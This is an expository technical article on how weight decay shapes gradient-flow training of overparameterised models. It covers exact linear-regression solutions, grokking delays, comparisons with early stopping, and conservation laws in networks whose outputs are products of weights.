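# How weight decay changes the gradient-flow training of overparameterised neural networks

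## Gradient flow, weight decay and implicit bias

Weight decay pulls each parameter of a neural network towards zero, in proportion to its size, while training fits the network to the data. Statisticians used the same method on linear models decades before it became routine in deep learning. It matters most when a network has more parameters than its data can determine. Many parameter settings then fit the training data perfectly, and weight decay affects which of them training reaches, by what route and after how long. Whether it also improves predictions on new data depends on the model and the task.

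### Training as a flow

A network computes a function f(θ; x) of an input x, where the vector θ holds all its parameters, or weights. Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss L(θ) measures how far the predictions fall from the targets, for instance as half the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(θ; xᵢ))²

The test loss is the same kind of average over examples not used in training. A network generalises well if it predicts unseen examples accurately.

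Gradient descent lowers the training loss in steps, each a short move in the direction of steepest decrease:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit as η goes to zero. The parameters then follow a continuous curve, with k steps of size η corresponding to a time t = kη:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Many theoretical results concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). But the flow has no step size and no noise from sampling the data in small batches, and both can matter in real training.

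Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ > 0 sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so the flow becomes

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

Without the loss term, every parameter would shrink as e^(−λt). With both terms, the penalised loss L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² never increases along the flow, although L(θ) alone can. The penalty enters only the training objective. As Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) state explicitly in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, error on new data is still measured from the network's output alone.

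Throughout, λ refers to the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where the factor of one half is a convention. Some papers write the penalty as λ‖θ‖², which has twice the gradient for the same λ, so their values of λ need doubling to match the ones here.

Software applies the pull in one of two ways. Coupled decay adds the penalty to the loss and takes the gradient of the sum. Decoupled decay leaves the loss alone and multiplies the parameters by a number slightly below one at each step. For plain gradient descent the two coincide, provided that number is 1 − ηλ, because both then give

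θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ − η∇L(θₖ)

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, state this equivalence and show that it fails for the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's past size. Under coupled decay, it also divides the decay term, so parameters with large gradients decay less. The equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). Gradient flow is the limit of plain gradient descent, so coupled and decoupled decay are equivalent there.

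### What the training loss leaves open

A model is overparameterised when it has so many parameters that many settings of them fit the training data exactly. Any setting with zero training loss is called an interpolating solution. Fitting n examples with one target number each means solving n equations in d unknown parameters. If d exceeds n and a solution exists, the solutions typically form a set of dimension d − n or more. This set is flat for a linear model and usually curved for a network.

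The loss and its gradient are both zero everywhere on this set. The training loss therefore gives no basis for preferring one interpolating solution to another, and a flow without decay stops once it reaches the set. In an early treatment of the problem, *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) wrote that the training set contains "no information that can help us choose between all these solutions". They also argued that one should not expect good generalisation from a network trained on fewer examples than it has weights.

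That expectation turned out to be too pessimistic. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with a single hidden layer on small images, without any penalty. On handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, even though the extra units could not improve the fit and, by the usual account, should have made the test error worse. They also randomised five per cent of the labels in small subsets of the data, and still saw no significant overfitting. They judged that the vast majority of a large network's weight settings with zero training error would do terribly on new data, so something about the optimisation had to be keeping training away from them.

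Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to end at some interpolating solutions rather than others, beyond what the training loss dictates. In the simplest case, linear regression, Vardi explains that gradient flow converges to the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, it ends at the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, even though the loss contains no norm term. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) write in *Compressive Sensing* that both the algorithm and settings such as the initialisation significantly influence which solution training reaches.

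### Two weights and one example

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) considers a two-weight model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained to add using a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits that example perfectly.

Training starts at (−1, 1). Since both inputs equal 1, the loss always pushes the two weights by the same amount, and it carries them to (0, 2), where the line is reached and the push stops. A flow without decay would stay there for good. The model would then compute 2x₂, which is right for 1 + 1 but gives 10 for 3 + 5. With decay, the weights go on to slide along the line until they come close to (1, 1), the point on it nearest the origin. There the model really does add. (They stop slightly short of the line, because decay also drags on the sum w₁ + w₂, and the loss pushes back only once there is some error to correct.)

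In the example, decay affects two parts of the parameter vector very differently. The constrained component lies in directions that change the predictions on the training data. Here it is the sum of the weights, which the loss keeps near 2. The orthogonal component lies in directions that leave those predictions unchanged. Here it is the difference between the weights, which decay can shrink to zero because the loss does not depend on it. In a linear model the separation is exact, and both motions have closed-form solutions. In a network the directions vary from point to point, and moving along an orthogonal one leaves the predictions unchanged only to first order.

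Musat ran the example with plain squared error as the loss and three decay strengths, equivalent to λ = 0.02, 0.2 and 0.4 in the convention used here. The training loss fell very low after about ten steps, while the test loss took a few hundred to do so. With smaller values of λ, the weights stayed closer to the line but moved along it more slowly.

In grokking, a model's performance on test data improves long after the model has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues coined the term in 2022, after seeing small transformers quickly fit a set of modular arithmetic problems but begin to answer unseen ones correctly only much later.

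Decay helps when the right rule happens to have small parameters. In the two-weight example, the training example fits the rule y = 2x₂ as well as it fits addition. If y = 2x₂ were the task, the flow without decay would reach exactly the right weights, (0, 2), and decay would pull them away. With independent inputs of mean zero and variance one, the expected squared test error is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Moving from (0, 2) to (1, 1) therefore lowers the error from 2 to 0 if the task is addition, but raises it from 0 to 2 if the task is doubling the second input.

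### How an explicit penalty has implicit effects

Weight decay adds an explicit penalty to the loss, but the minimisers of the penalised loss may not fully describe its effect on training. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) studies these minimisers for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Under suitable conditions on the loss, as λ goes to zero, the minimisers stay bounded and approach parameter settings of the smallest norm among all those that minimise the unpenalised loss.

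This describes an endpoint but does not guarantee that a flow from a given starting point reaches it. Even a tiny λ can change where the flow ends. In the two-weight example, the flow with λ = 0 ends at (0, 2), while the flow with any small positive λ ends near (1, 1), taking longer to get there as λ gets smaller. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, identify this difference with grokking, since letting time go to infinity and then λ to zero gives a different endpoint from taking the limits in the opposite order. For linear regression started at zero, the two endpoints are the same because the flow finds the minimum-norm solution even without weight decay. However, *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the flow's endpoint and the minimum-norm solution differ outside the kernel regime, in which a wide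 network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

The training path also affects generalisation, even between runs that end at the same penalised loss. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a standard image classifier with the same λ but different initial step sizes, then lowered the step size to a common small value. The runs finished with the same parameter norm and training loss, but their test errors differed, and only runs that began with large steps achieved the best results. This is good evidence that the final penalised loss does not determine generalisation, but weaker evidence about gradient flow, because the mechanism the paper proposes needs large steps and batch noise, which gradient flow lacks.

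Switching decay off partway makes a clearer case for the flow. If this happens when the two weights have reached (0.5, 1.5), they stay there because the loss gradient is zero along the line. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) found that past decay also matters in models whose effective coefficients are functions of the trained parameters, such as products of them. In these models, the accumulated decay changes the geometry of all later training, even after λ has dropped to zero. It can shift the bias from solutions with a small sum of squared coefficients (an L2 bias) towards solutions with a small sum of absolute values (an L1 bias), which tend to have few non-zero entries.

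A penalty on parameters can amount to a quite different penalty on the function they compute. Take a single ReLU unit, v·max(0, w·x), with output weight v and input weights w. Doubling v and halving w leaves the function unchanged but can change the penalty. With v = 1 and a vector w of length 4, half the sum of squares is 8.5. With v = 2 and w halved to length 2, it is 4. For a given function, the penalty is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals |v|·‖w‖. Doubling the function therefore doubles this minimum penalty, whereas in a plain linear model it would quadruple the penalty.

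Across a whole layer, penalising the sum of squared parameters acts like penalising the sum of the absolute values of the units' contributions, which favours solutions with few active units. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, penalising the squared weights of both layers gives the same result as penalising the absolute values of the output weights while limiting each unit's input weights to length one.

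*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) defines the representation cost of a function as the smallest penalty among all parameter settings that compute it. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^L and the penalty by s², so the cost grows as the 2/L power of the function's size. For more than two layers, Ongie and Parhi show that under suitable conditions the set of functions with cost at most one is not convex, as it would be if the cost were a norm.

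### From ridge regression to the training path

The penalty is older than neural networks and has roots in Tikhonov's work in the 1940s on problems with unstable solutions. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, applied it to regression with strongly correlated inputs, where least-squares coefficients are very sensitive to noise. They proved that some positive amount of shrinkage always brings the estimates closer to the true coefficients on average, because a little shrinkage reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. They assumed enough data for a unique least-squares solution, so their result does not cover overparameterised models. Krogh and Hertz, who credited Geoffrey Hinton's 1987 work with showing that decay could help networks, found that in a linear network, decay of the right size suppresses noise in the targets, and any decay, however small, selects the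 zero-error solution with the shortest weight vector.

Both analyses mainly concern where training ends, but interest has since moved towards how it gets there. Wang and colleagues attribute this shift to overparameterisation, because once a model can represent solutions of very different quality, what it can represent no longer explains its test performance. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also reports growing interest in complete trajectories. Practitioners routinely credit weight decay with stabilising training. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) tests this belief.

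D'Angelo and colleagues take the new view furthest, concluding that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern deep learning and helps only by changing the training dynamics. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and from language models that see most of their data once and so have little opportunity to overfit. The conclusion is too strong for overparameterised models in general, because in the two-weight example the improvement on addition comes entirely from moving to a smaller-norm solution, without noise or large steps.

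## Linear regression with more parameters than data

A linear model predicts f(θ; x) = θ·x, where x is the raw input or a fixed list of features computed from it. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is linear in the parameters, so the flow can be solved exactly for every λ and time t.

### The exact solution

Put the n training inputs into the rows of a matrix X with d columns, where d > n, and the targets into a vector y. The training loss is ‖Xθ − y‖²/2n, and the flow with weight decay is

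dθ/dt = −Xᵀ(Xθ − y)/n − λθ

The parameter space splits into two perpendicular subspaces, the row space and the null space of X. The row space contains every weighted sum of the training inputs. The null space contains every vector v with Xv = 0, that is, every vector perpendicular to all the training inputs. Adding such a vector to θ changes no training prediction, so the constrained component of θ is its part in the row space, and the orthogonal component is its part in the null space. If the n training inputs are linearly independent, the row space has n dimensions and the null space has d − n.

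To solve the flow, take the eigenvectors of the matrix H = XᵀX/n as coordinate axes. Axes with a positive eigenvalue h span the row space, and h is the average squared size of the training inputs along that axis. The remaining axes have eigenvalue zero and span the null space. Let q be the coordinate of θ along one axis, and let a be the coordinate of the minimum-norm solution there. (That solution lies entirely in the row space, so a is zero along every null-space axis.) If the data allow an exact fit, each coordinate follows its own equation, independent of the rest:

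dq/dt = −h(q − a) − λq

For a constrained coordinate, with h > 0, the solution is

q(t) = q∞ + (q(0) − q∞)e^(−(h+λ)t), where q∞ = a·h/(h + λ)

For an orthogonal coordinate, h is zero, the loss term drops out, and

q(t) = q(0)e^(−λt)

Without weight decay, the orthogonal component keeps its starting value throughout training. Decay shrinks all its coordinates by the same factor e^(−λt), so it gets shorter without changing direction. Decay also makes each constrained coordinate relax at rate h + λ instead of h and settle at h/(h + λ) times its fitted value.

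With h = 1 and λ = 0.01, a constrained coordinate covers half the distance to its endpoint in 0.69 units of time and ends at 99 per cent of the fitted value. An orthogonal coordinate takes 69 units to halve. The rates differ this much only when h is much larger than λ. With the same λ but h = 0.001, a constrained coordinate would end at 9 per cent of its fitted value and approach that endpoint almost as slowly as the orthogonal coordinate decays.

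### Why the two limits do not commute

In Stark and Steinberger (2025), *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, the endpoints appear in exact form for gradient descent with any constant step size below 2/(h_max + λ), where h_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. With λ > 0, descent converges to the ridge solution from every starting point. With λ = 0, it converges to the minimum-norm solution plus the null-space part of the starting weights. Since the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ goes to zero, the order of the limits matters:

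- Training forever and then letting λ → 0 gives θ_min.
- Letting λ → 0 and then training forever gives θ_min + Pθ(0).

Here θ_min is the minimum-norm solution and P is the projection onto the null space. The endpoints agree only if the starting weights have no component in the null space.

The orthogonal component depends on λ and t only through their product. If training runs for a time t = c/λ, a fraction e^(−c) of the component remains, however small λ is. Whether a given λ counts as small or large therefore depends on how long training lasts. With λ = 10⁻⁴, about 99 per cent of the orthogonal component remains at t = 100, and less than 0.01 per cent remains at t = 100,000. Boursier and colleagues prove a version of this two-phase behaviour for curved solution sets.

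### Addition from one example, in numbers

The model that learns addition from 1 + 1 = 2 has two weights and one training input, (1, 1). Its matrix H has eigenvalue 2 along the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (−1, 1). The natural coordinates are therefore the sum S = w₁ + w₂ and the difference D = w₂ − w₁. From the start at (−1, 1), where S = 0 and D = 2, the solution is

S(t) = 4/(2 + λ) · (1 − e^(−(2+λ)t)), D(t) = 2e^(−λt)

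Musat omits the factor of one half from both the loss and the penalty. Restoring both factors gives the same path at half the speed. The weakest decay in that experiment is equivalent to 0.02 with plain squared error, which becomes λ = 0.01 with half the squared error. The table shows the flow at that value, and the test error is again the squared distance of the weights from (1, 1).

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Test error |
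|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.0001 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

By t = 3 the model has fitted its example, and its weights are near (0, 2). At t = 100, λt = 1, so the difference between the weights has fallen from 2 to 2/e, or about 0.74. The model then outputs 8.7 for 3 + 5, where the flow without decay would still give 10. With λ = 0.001, the weights would have moved only to about (0.09, 1.90) by then. Between t = 3 and t = 500, the training loss hardly changes, while the test error falls by a factor of more than ten thousand.

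Musat also trained a model with three weights on the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, from four starting points. In each run, the weights first reached the plane of zero loss and then moved in a straight line towards (1, 1, 1). The path is straight because, in the exact solution, the two orthogonal coordinates shrink in proportion to each other once the constrained coordinate has settled.

### Null directions that matter and null directions that do not

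Only part of the orthogonal component affects predictions on new inputs. Suppose the inputs are images, with black pixels coded as zero. If a pixel is black in every training image, the training data do not constrain its weight. That weight still affects predictions on new images where the pixel is bright, but it has no effect if the pixel is black in every image the model could receive.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, makes this distinction precise by comparing H with its population counterpart, the expected value of xxᵀ. The null space of the population matrix contains the directions that don't change the prediction for any input, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. When the training inputs are drawn at random from the population, this null space almost surely lies inside the null space of H. Kim uses the term "grokking subspace" for the part of H's null space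 that is perpendicular to the population matrix's null space. Its directions leave every training prediction unchanged but change the function elsewhere.

Weight decay shrinks the weights at the same rate along both kinds of null direction, but only motion in the grokking subspace can change test error late in training. A falling weight norm is therefore weak evidence that generalisation is improving, since much of the fall may be in directions that affect no prediction.

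Kim checked the algebra on a synthetic model with 60 parameters, 20-dimensional inputs and 8 training examples. In this model, the fit constrains 8 directions in parameter space, the grokking subspace has 12, and the other 40 affect no prediction. Perturbing the weights along those 40 directions left every prediction unchanged. Perturbing them within the grokking subspace changed only predictions away from the training inputs, while perturbing them along the 8 constrained directions also changed the training predictions. In another test, Kim waited until step 3,000, long after the model had fit the data, and multiplied the weights' component in the grokking subspace by factors from 0.03 to 30. The training predictions moved by no more than rounding error, but the time at which the component fell below a fixed threshold shifted in proportion to the logarithm of the factor, as exponential decay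 implies. Kim presents these runs as checks that the theorem and code agree, and they are not evidence that large networks behave this way.

### Counting in steps, with momentum

Practitioners count training in steps and usually add momentum, so that each step repeats a fraction β of the one before. Kim studies this rule with coupled decay:

vₖ₊₁ = βvₖ − η(∇L(θₖ) + λθₖ), θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + vₖ₊₁

Along a null direction the loss exerts no force, and decay contributes a push of −ηλq at each step. Momentum repeats that push in later steps with weights β, β² and so on, which add up to a total of 1/(1 − β) pushes. The coordinate therefore shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step, and the number of steps it needs to fall from q₀ to ε is approximately

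k ≈ (1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(q₀/ε)

The approximation holds when ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)². Kim also gives the exact decay factor per step, which is the larger root ρ of ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0. Across 36 combinations of λ, η and β in the synthetic model, the measured decay rates matched this root to within 0.01 per cent, and the step counts were within 2.2 per cent of the prediction. The law agrees with the gradient-flow solution if k steps correspond to time t = kη/(1 − β).

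Decoupled decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ directly, without passing through the momentum term, so momentum does not amplify it. An orthogonal coordinate then needs about ln(q₀/ε)/(ηλ) steps, about 1/(1 − β) times as many as under coupled decay. With η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95, shrinking the orthogonal component by a factor of e takes about 480 steps under coupled decay and 10,000 under decoupled decay.

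The endpoint changes as well. Setting the decoupled update to rest gives ∇L(θ) = −(1 − β)λθ, which is the condition for a ridge solution with (1 − β)λ in place of λ. In a linear model with momentum, decoupled decay of strength λ therefore acts much like coupled decay of strength (1 − β)λ. Anyone who compares grokking delays between two training setups needs to know which kind of decay each one used, since at β = 0.95 the difference is about twentyfold. (Kim's result covers the update rules as written here, and software packages implement several variants.)

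### A proof of grokking in ridge regression

To establish grokking, one must show not only a slow drift but also that the early solution generalises poorly and the late one generalises well. Boursier and colleagues' general theorem shows neither of the last two, but *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) shows both for linear regression. In its setting, a linear student model with m fixed features learns from n examples that a linear teacher model has labelled without noise. The student's initial weights are independent and Gaussian with variance ν², and it is trained by gradient descent with step size η and no momentum.

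They prove three stages, which together hold with high probability:

1. The training loss falls below a chosen level ε early on.
2. The test loss stays above a chosen level c, at least as large as ε, until long afterwards.
3. The weights approach a ridge solution, and the test loss eventually drops below ε.

The proof follows the two components separately. The orthogonal component starts with a squared length of roughly (m − n)ν², and its length shrinks by only a fraction ηλ per step. While it remains much longer than the teacher's weight vector, the student cannot be close to the teacher. For the third stage, Xu and colleagues use the small norm of the ridge solution. A standard bound on the gap between training and test loss for linear models of limited norm then shows that the ridge solution generalises if n is large enough and λ is small enough.

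Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is at least ε, and t₂ the first at which the test loss is at most c. The bounds are

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ(0)‖²/ε) / (2ηh_min)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν² / [2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²]) / (4ηλ)

where h_min is the smallest positive eigenvalue of H, b is the greatest length of a feature vector, θ* is the teacher's weight vector, and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the population matrix. The strength of decay appears only in the bound on t₂, so the delay t₂ − t₁ grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

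Their experiments use n = 100, m = 1000, λ = 10⁻⁴, ν² = 1 and η = 1 as defaults, with Gaussian features of variance 1/m, a teacher vector of length one, and 0.01 as the threshold for both losses. They varied one setting at a time:

- **Decay.** Weaker decay lengthened t₂ in proportion to 1/λ.
- **Sample size.** Fewer examples shortened t₁ and so widened the gap.
- **Dimension.** More features had little effect on either time.
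- **Initial scale.** Larger starting weights increased both times, in proportion to ln ν².

The exact solution explains most of this. Once the student has fitted the data, the orthogonal component contributes about (1 − n/m)ν² to the test loss. This is 0.9 at the default settings and falls as e^(−2ηλk) after k steps, so reaching 0.01 should take about 23,000 steps. Xu and colleagues' lower bound for Gaussian features guarantees that it takes at least roughly 12,000. The predicted number of steps depends on the dimension only through the ratio n/m, which is already small, and on the initial scale only through a logarithm. The sample size affects t₁ because the positive eigenvalues of H are of order 1/n for these features, so the student fits a smaller sample faster.

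The experiment tests the formulas for the delay well, but it demonstrates little learning. A student with all its weights at zero has a test loss of ‖θ*‖²/m = 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for success. With 100 examples in 1000 dimensions, the part of the teacher that the data determine accounts for about a tenth of its squared length, so a perfect fit with no orthogonal component would lower that loss only to about 0.0009. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.9 to 0.01 therefore comes from shrinking the student's random starting weights rather than from learning about the teacher.

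The theorem is similarly weak when the features vary equally in all directions. Its condition on n only allows ε of order b²‖θ*‖²/√n or larger, whereas zero weights already achieve b²‖θ*‖²/m or less. When a few directions carry most of the variance, zero weights can do much worse, so the guarantee is more informative.

In the exact solution, the orthogonal component's contribution to the test loss declines smoothly from the first step, with no plateau. This also casts doubt on the picture of grokking as a long wait followed by a sudden improvement. Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes a steady exponential decline look like a late drop. Xu and colleagues also used a measure closer to accuracy, the share of inputs with squared error below a fixed tolerance, and found the familiar plateau. In this model the plateau comes from the tolerance threshold, since the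 weights move steadily throughout.

Xu and colleagues found similar delays in a network with 10,000 ReLU units. They trained only the output weights and left the hidden weights at their random starting values, so the network is linear in the trained weights and the same split applies. The match was incomplete, because a larger initial scale mainly widened the gap between test and training loss and did not prolong the delay much.

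### Weight decay compared with stopping early

If training starts from zero, there is no orthogonal component to remove, so decay can act only on the constrained one. Stopping the flow early without decay also keeps the weights small. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compare the two methods in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Along an axis with eigenvalue h, ridge regression keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of the fitted value, while the flow at time t reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−th). No single stopping time makes these fractions equal for every h, but t = 1/λ brings them fairly close. When h = λ, ridge keeps 50 per cent and the stopped flow reaches 63 per cent. When h = 10λ, the figures are 91 per cent and more than 99.99 per cent.

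Under this matching, Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the true weights is at most 1.69 times as large for the stopped flow as for ridge, at every t and for any true weights. The proof uses two inequalities, written with x = th. The first shows that the stopped flow leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the signal unlearned, which is at most the 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves. The second shows that the stopped flow passes on more of the noise in the targets, by a factor of at most 1.2985 in amplitude, which squares to 1.69. They prove the same bound for prediction error on new inputs, but only on average over true weights that point in random directions. If each method uses its best setting, this average error is at most 1.22 times as large for early stopping as for ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1000 features, the best errors differed by less than half a per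 cent.

Later papers reach different but compatible conclusions about whether ridge or early stopping is better, because they make different assumptions about the true weights. Stark and Steinberger conclude that a well-chosen penalty can approach the best possible error, but early stopping cannot, except in degenerate cases. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, conclude that early stopping dominates ridge.

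Stark and Steinberger assume that the true weights have no preferred direction, which makes ridge optimal when λ = σ²d/(τ²n), where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the expected squared length of the true weights. With at least this much decay, the expected test error falls throughout training, so there is no reason to stop early. Without decay, it typically falls and then rises, because longer training fits more of the signal but also more of the noise. Even at the best stopping time, the expected error is higher than that of the best ridge solution, because no single time is best for every eigenvalue. Ali and colleagues show that, under the same assumption, it is at most 22 per cent higher.

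Wu and colleagues allow the true weights to favour some directions. Under conditions on the inputs and a bound on the signal-to-noise ratio, they prove that the error from early stopping is at most a constant factor larger than the error from ridge (explicit weight decay), and is sometimes smaller by a power of n. The advantage appears when the signal lies mainly in directions with large eigenvalues. In a direction with eigenvalue h, ridge leaves a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the signal unlearned, whereas the fraction that early stopping leaves shrinks exponentially in th. In one class of problems, with eigenvalues falling as 1/i² and a strongly concentrated signal, the worst-case error falls as n^(−4/5) for ridge and at least as fast as n^(−8/9) for early stopping. Ignoring constants, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.4 at a million examples.

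### When removing the orthogonal component helps

Write z for the orthogonal component of the starting weights and z* for that of the true weights. With independent inputs of mean zero and variance one, the null space contributes

‖e^(−λt)z − z*‖² = e^(−2λt)‖z‖² − 2e^(−λt) z·z* + ‖z*‖²

to the squared test error. Over the whole of training this changes from ‖z − z*‖² to ‖z*‖², so complete removal helps exactly when ‖z‖² exceeds 2z·z*. If the starting weights are random with mean zero and have nothing to do with the task, the middle term averages to zero, and on average the drift lowers the test error from start to finish. The gain is the error that the random start had added, and a start at zero would have avoided both the error and the delay.

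The outcome is different when the starting weights already contain something useful. Suppose the two-weight model has the same start and the same single example, but the task is to compute 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, which also gives 2 for the input (1, 1). With λ = 0.01, the test error is about 0.5 just after the fit, drops almost to zero near t = 69 as the weights pass the right answer, and then climbs back to 0.5 as they continue to (1, 1). Kim's general formula for the late test loss allows for this because it contains a term proportional to e^(−λt), which can have either sign, and another proportional to e^(−2λt), which is never negative. Kim claims an improvement towards the best possible test loss only when the true weights lie in the span of the training inputs, so that z* is zero. A penalty centred on the initial weights rather than zero would leave the orthogonal component in place.

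No amount of decay can recover z*, because the training data contain no information about it. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which this hurts prediction even without noise. The entire signal lies in one direction with variance n^(−0.9), and there are at least n² − 1 other directions, each with a tiny variance. The minimum-norm solution fits the targets partly through these irrelevant directions, because spreading the fit over many of them adds little to the norm. Gradient descent from zero then has an expected error of at least the order of n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, achieves the order of (log n)/n. Positive decay does not help, because it shrinks a signal that is already too small. They also cite earlier work in which a negative λ, which pushes the weights away from zero, beats the minimum-norm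 solution in some high-dimensional problems with little noise.

Noise in the targets enters through the constrained component. A tiny λ therefore leaves almost all of the fitted noise in place, even though it removes the orthogonal component if training lasts long enough. Halving the noise along an axis requires λ = h, which also halves the signal there.

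## Curved sets of zero-loss solutions

The zero-loss solutions of a network usually form a curved set, unlike those of linear regression, because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. With a small λ, training still fits the data quickly and then drifts slowly, but the drift follows this set and does not always lead to the minimum-norm solution.

### A product of two parameters

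The smallest nonlinear case has two parameters, x and y, an output xy and a single target, 1. With the loss (xy − 1)²/2, the interpolating solutions form the hyperbola xy = 1, and the flow with weight decay is

dx/dt = −(xy − 1)y − λx

dy/dt = −(xy − 1)x − λy

Multiplying the first equation by 2x and the second by 2y gives the rates of change of x² and y². The loss contributes −2(xy − 1)xy to both, so it cancels from their difference:

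d(x² − y²)/dt = −2λ(x² − y²)

x² − y² stays constant during training without weight decay, but weight decay makes it shrink as e^(−2λt), whether or not the model has fitted its target.

Without decay, the conserved value determines where the flow ends. From (2, 0), for instance, the flow follows the curve x² − y² = 4 and converges to (2.06, 0.49), where that curve meets the hyperbola. The interpolating solution closest to the start is (2.11, 0.47), so the rule from linear regression, that the flow converges to the nearest solution, fails even with two parameters.

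To see the effect of decay alone, start at (2, 0.5), where the loss is zero, and set λ = 0.01.

| Time t | x | y | x² − y² | x² + y² | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 50 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 2.42 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 2.04 | 0.00005 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 1.98 | 0.00005 |
| Limit | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0 | 1.98 | 0.00005 |

The smaller weight, y, nearly doubles, even though decay constantly pulls it towards zero. Decay pulls the product slightly below 1, so the gradient of the loss pushes each weight up in proportion to the other. The smaller weight therefore gets the stronger push, which outweighs the decay.

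At the endpoint both rates are zero, so (1 − xy)y = λx and (1 − xy)x = λy. Together these require x² = y². With both weights positive, x = y and 1 − x² = λ, which gives x = y = √(1 − λ) = √0.99. For λ of 1 or more, no such point exists and the flow shrinks both weights to zero. Ridge regression, by contrast, shrinks a fitted coordinate but never removes it.

This movement does not improve test error. The weights lose more than half of their squared length, but the model's output falls by only one per cent, because every point on the hyperbola gives the same output. In Kim's terms, the drift is along a direction that affects no prediction. The sharpness does change, falling from 4.25 to about 2, because it equals x² + y² at every zero-loss point of this model.

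### Conservation laws and balanced layers

The law for x² − y² comes from a symmetry, since multiplying x by a number and dividing y by the same number leaves the output unchanged. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) generalised this by finding transformations of the parameters that leave the loss unchanged for every dataset and deriving a conserved quantity from each.

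For a ReLU unit with input weights w and output weight v, the symmetry is again a rescaling, so L(αw, v/α) is the same for every α > 0. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

w·∇_w L − v ∂L/∂v = 0

The loss therefore changes ‖w‖² and v² at equal rates, and only decay affects their difference:

d(‖w‖² − v²)/dt = −2λ(‖w‖² − v²)

The derivation doesn't use the data, the form of the loss or the rest of the network. Other symmetries have their own laws. Many classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that don't change when the same constant is added to every score. The sum of the weights from one hidden unit to all the scores is therefore constant under the unpenalised flow, and with decay it shrinks as e^(−λt). This is half the decay rate of ‖w‖² − v², because the sum is linear in the weights and ‖w‖² − v² is quadratic.

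Kunin and colleagues tested these formulas on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, which they trained on small photographs for 100 epochs with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 256. The weight sums in the last layer followed the predicted exponentials for each strength of decay. The differences in squared norm between neighbouring convolutional layers also depended on the gradients during training, because the steps were finite. A formula with a term for this effect matched the runs closely, and the exponential dominated when decay was strong enough. The weight sums are the stronger test because their whole course can be predicted from λ and the initial weights alone, whereas the formula for the norm differences needs gradient sizes recorded during the run.

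Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) prove in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, under a mild condition, every quantity that stays constant with decay has the form H(e^(λt)θ), where H is a quantity that stays constant without it. In the product model, the quantity that stays constant with decay is e^(2λt)(x² − y²). If λ varies during training, its integral over time replaces λt. The imbalance x² − y² therefore depends on the schedule only through this integral, and it stays at its current value once decay is turned off.

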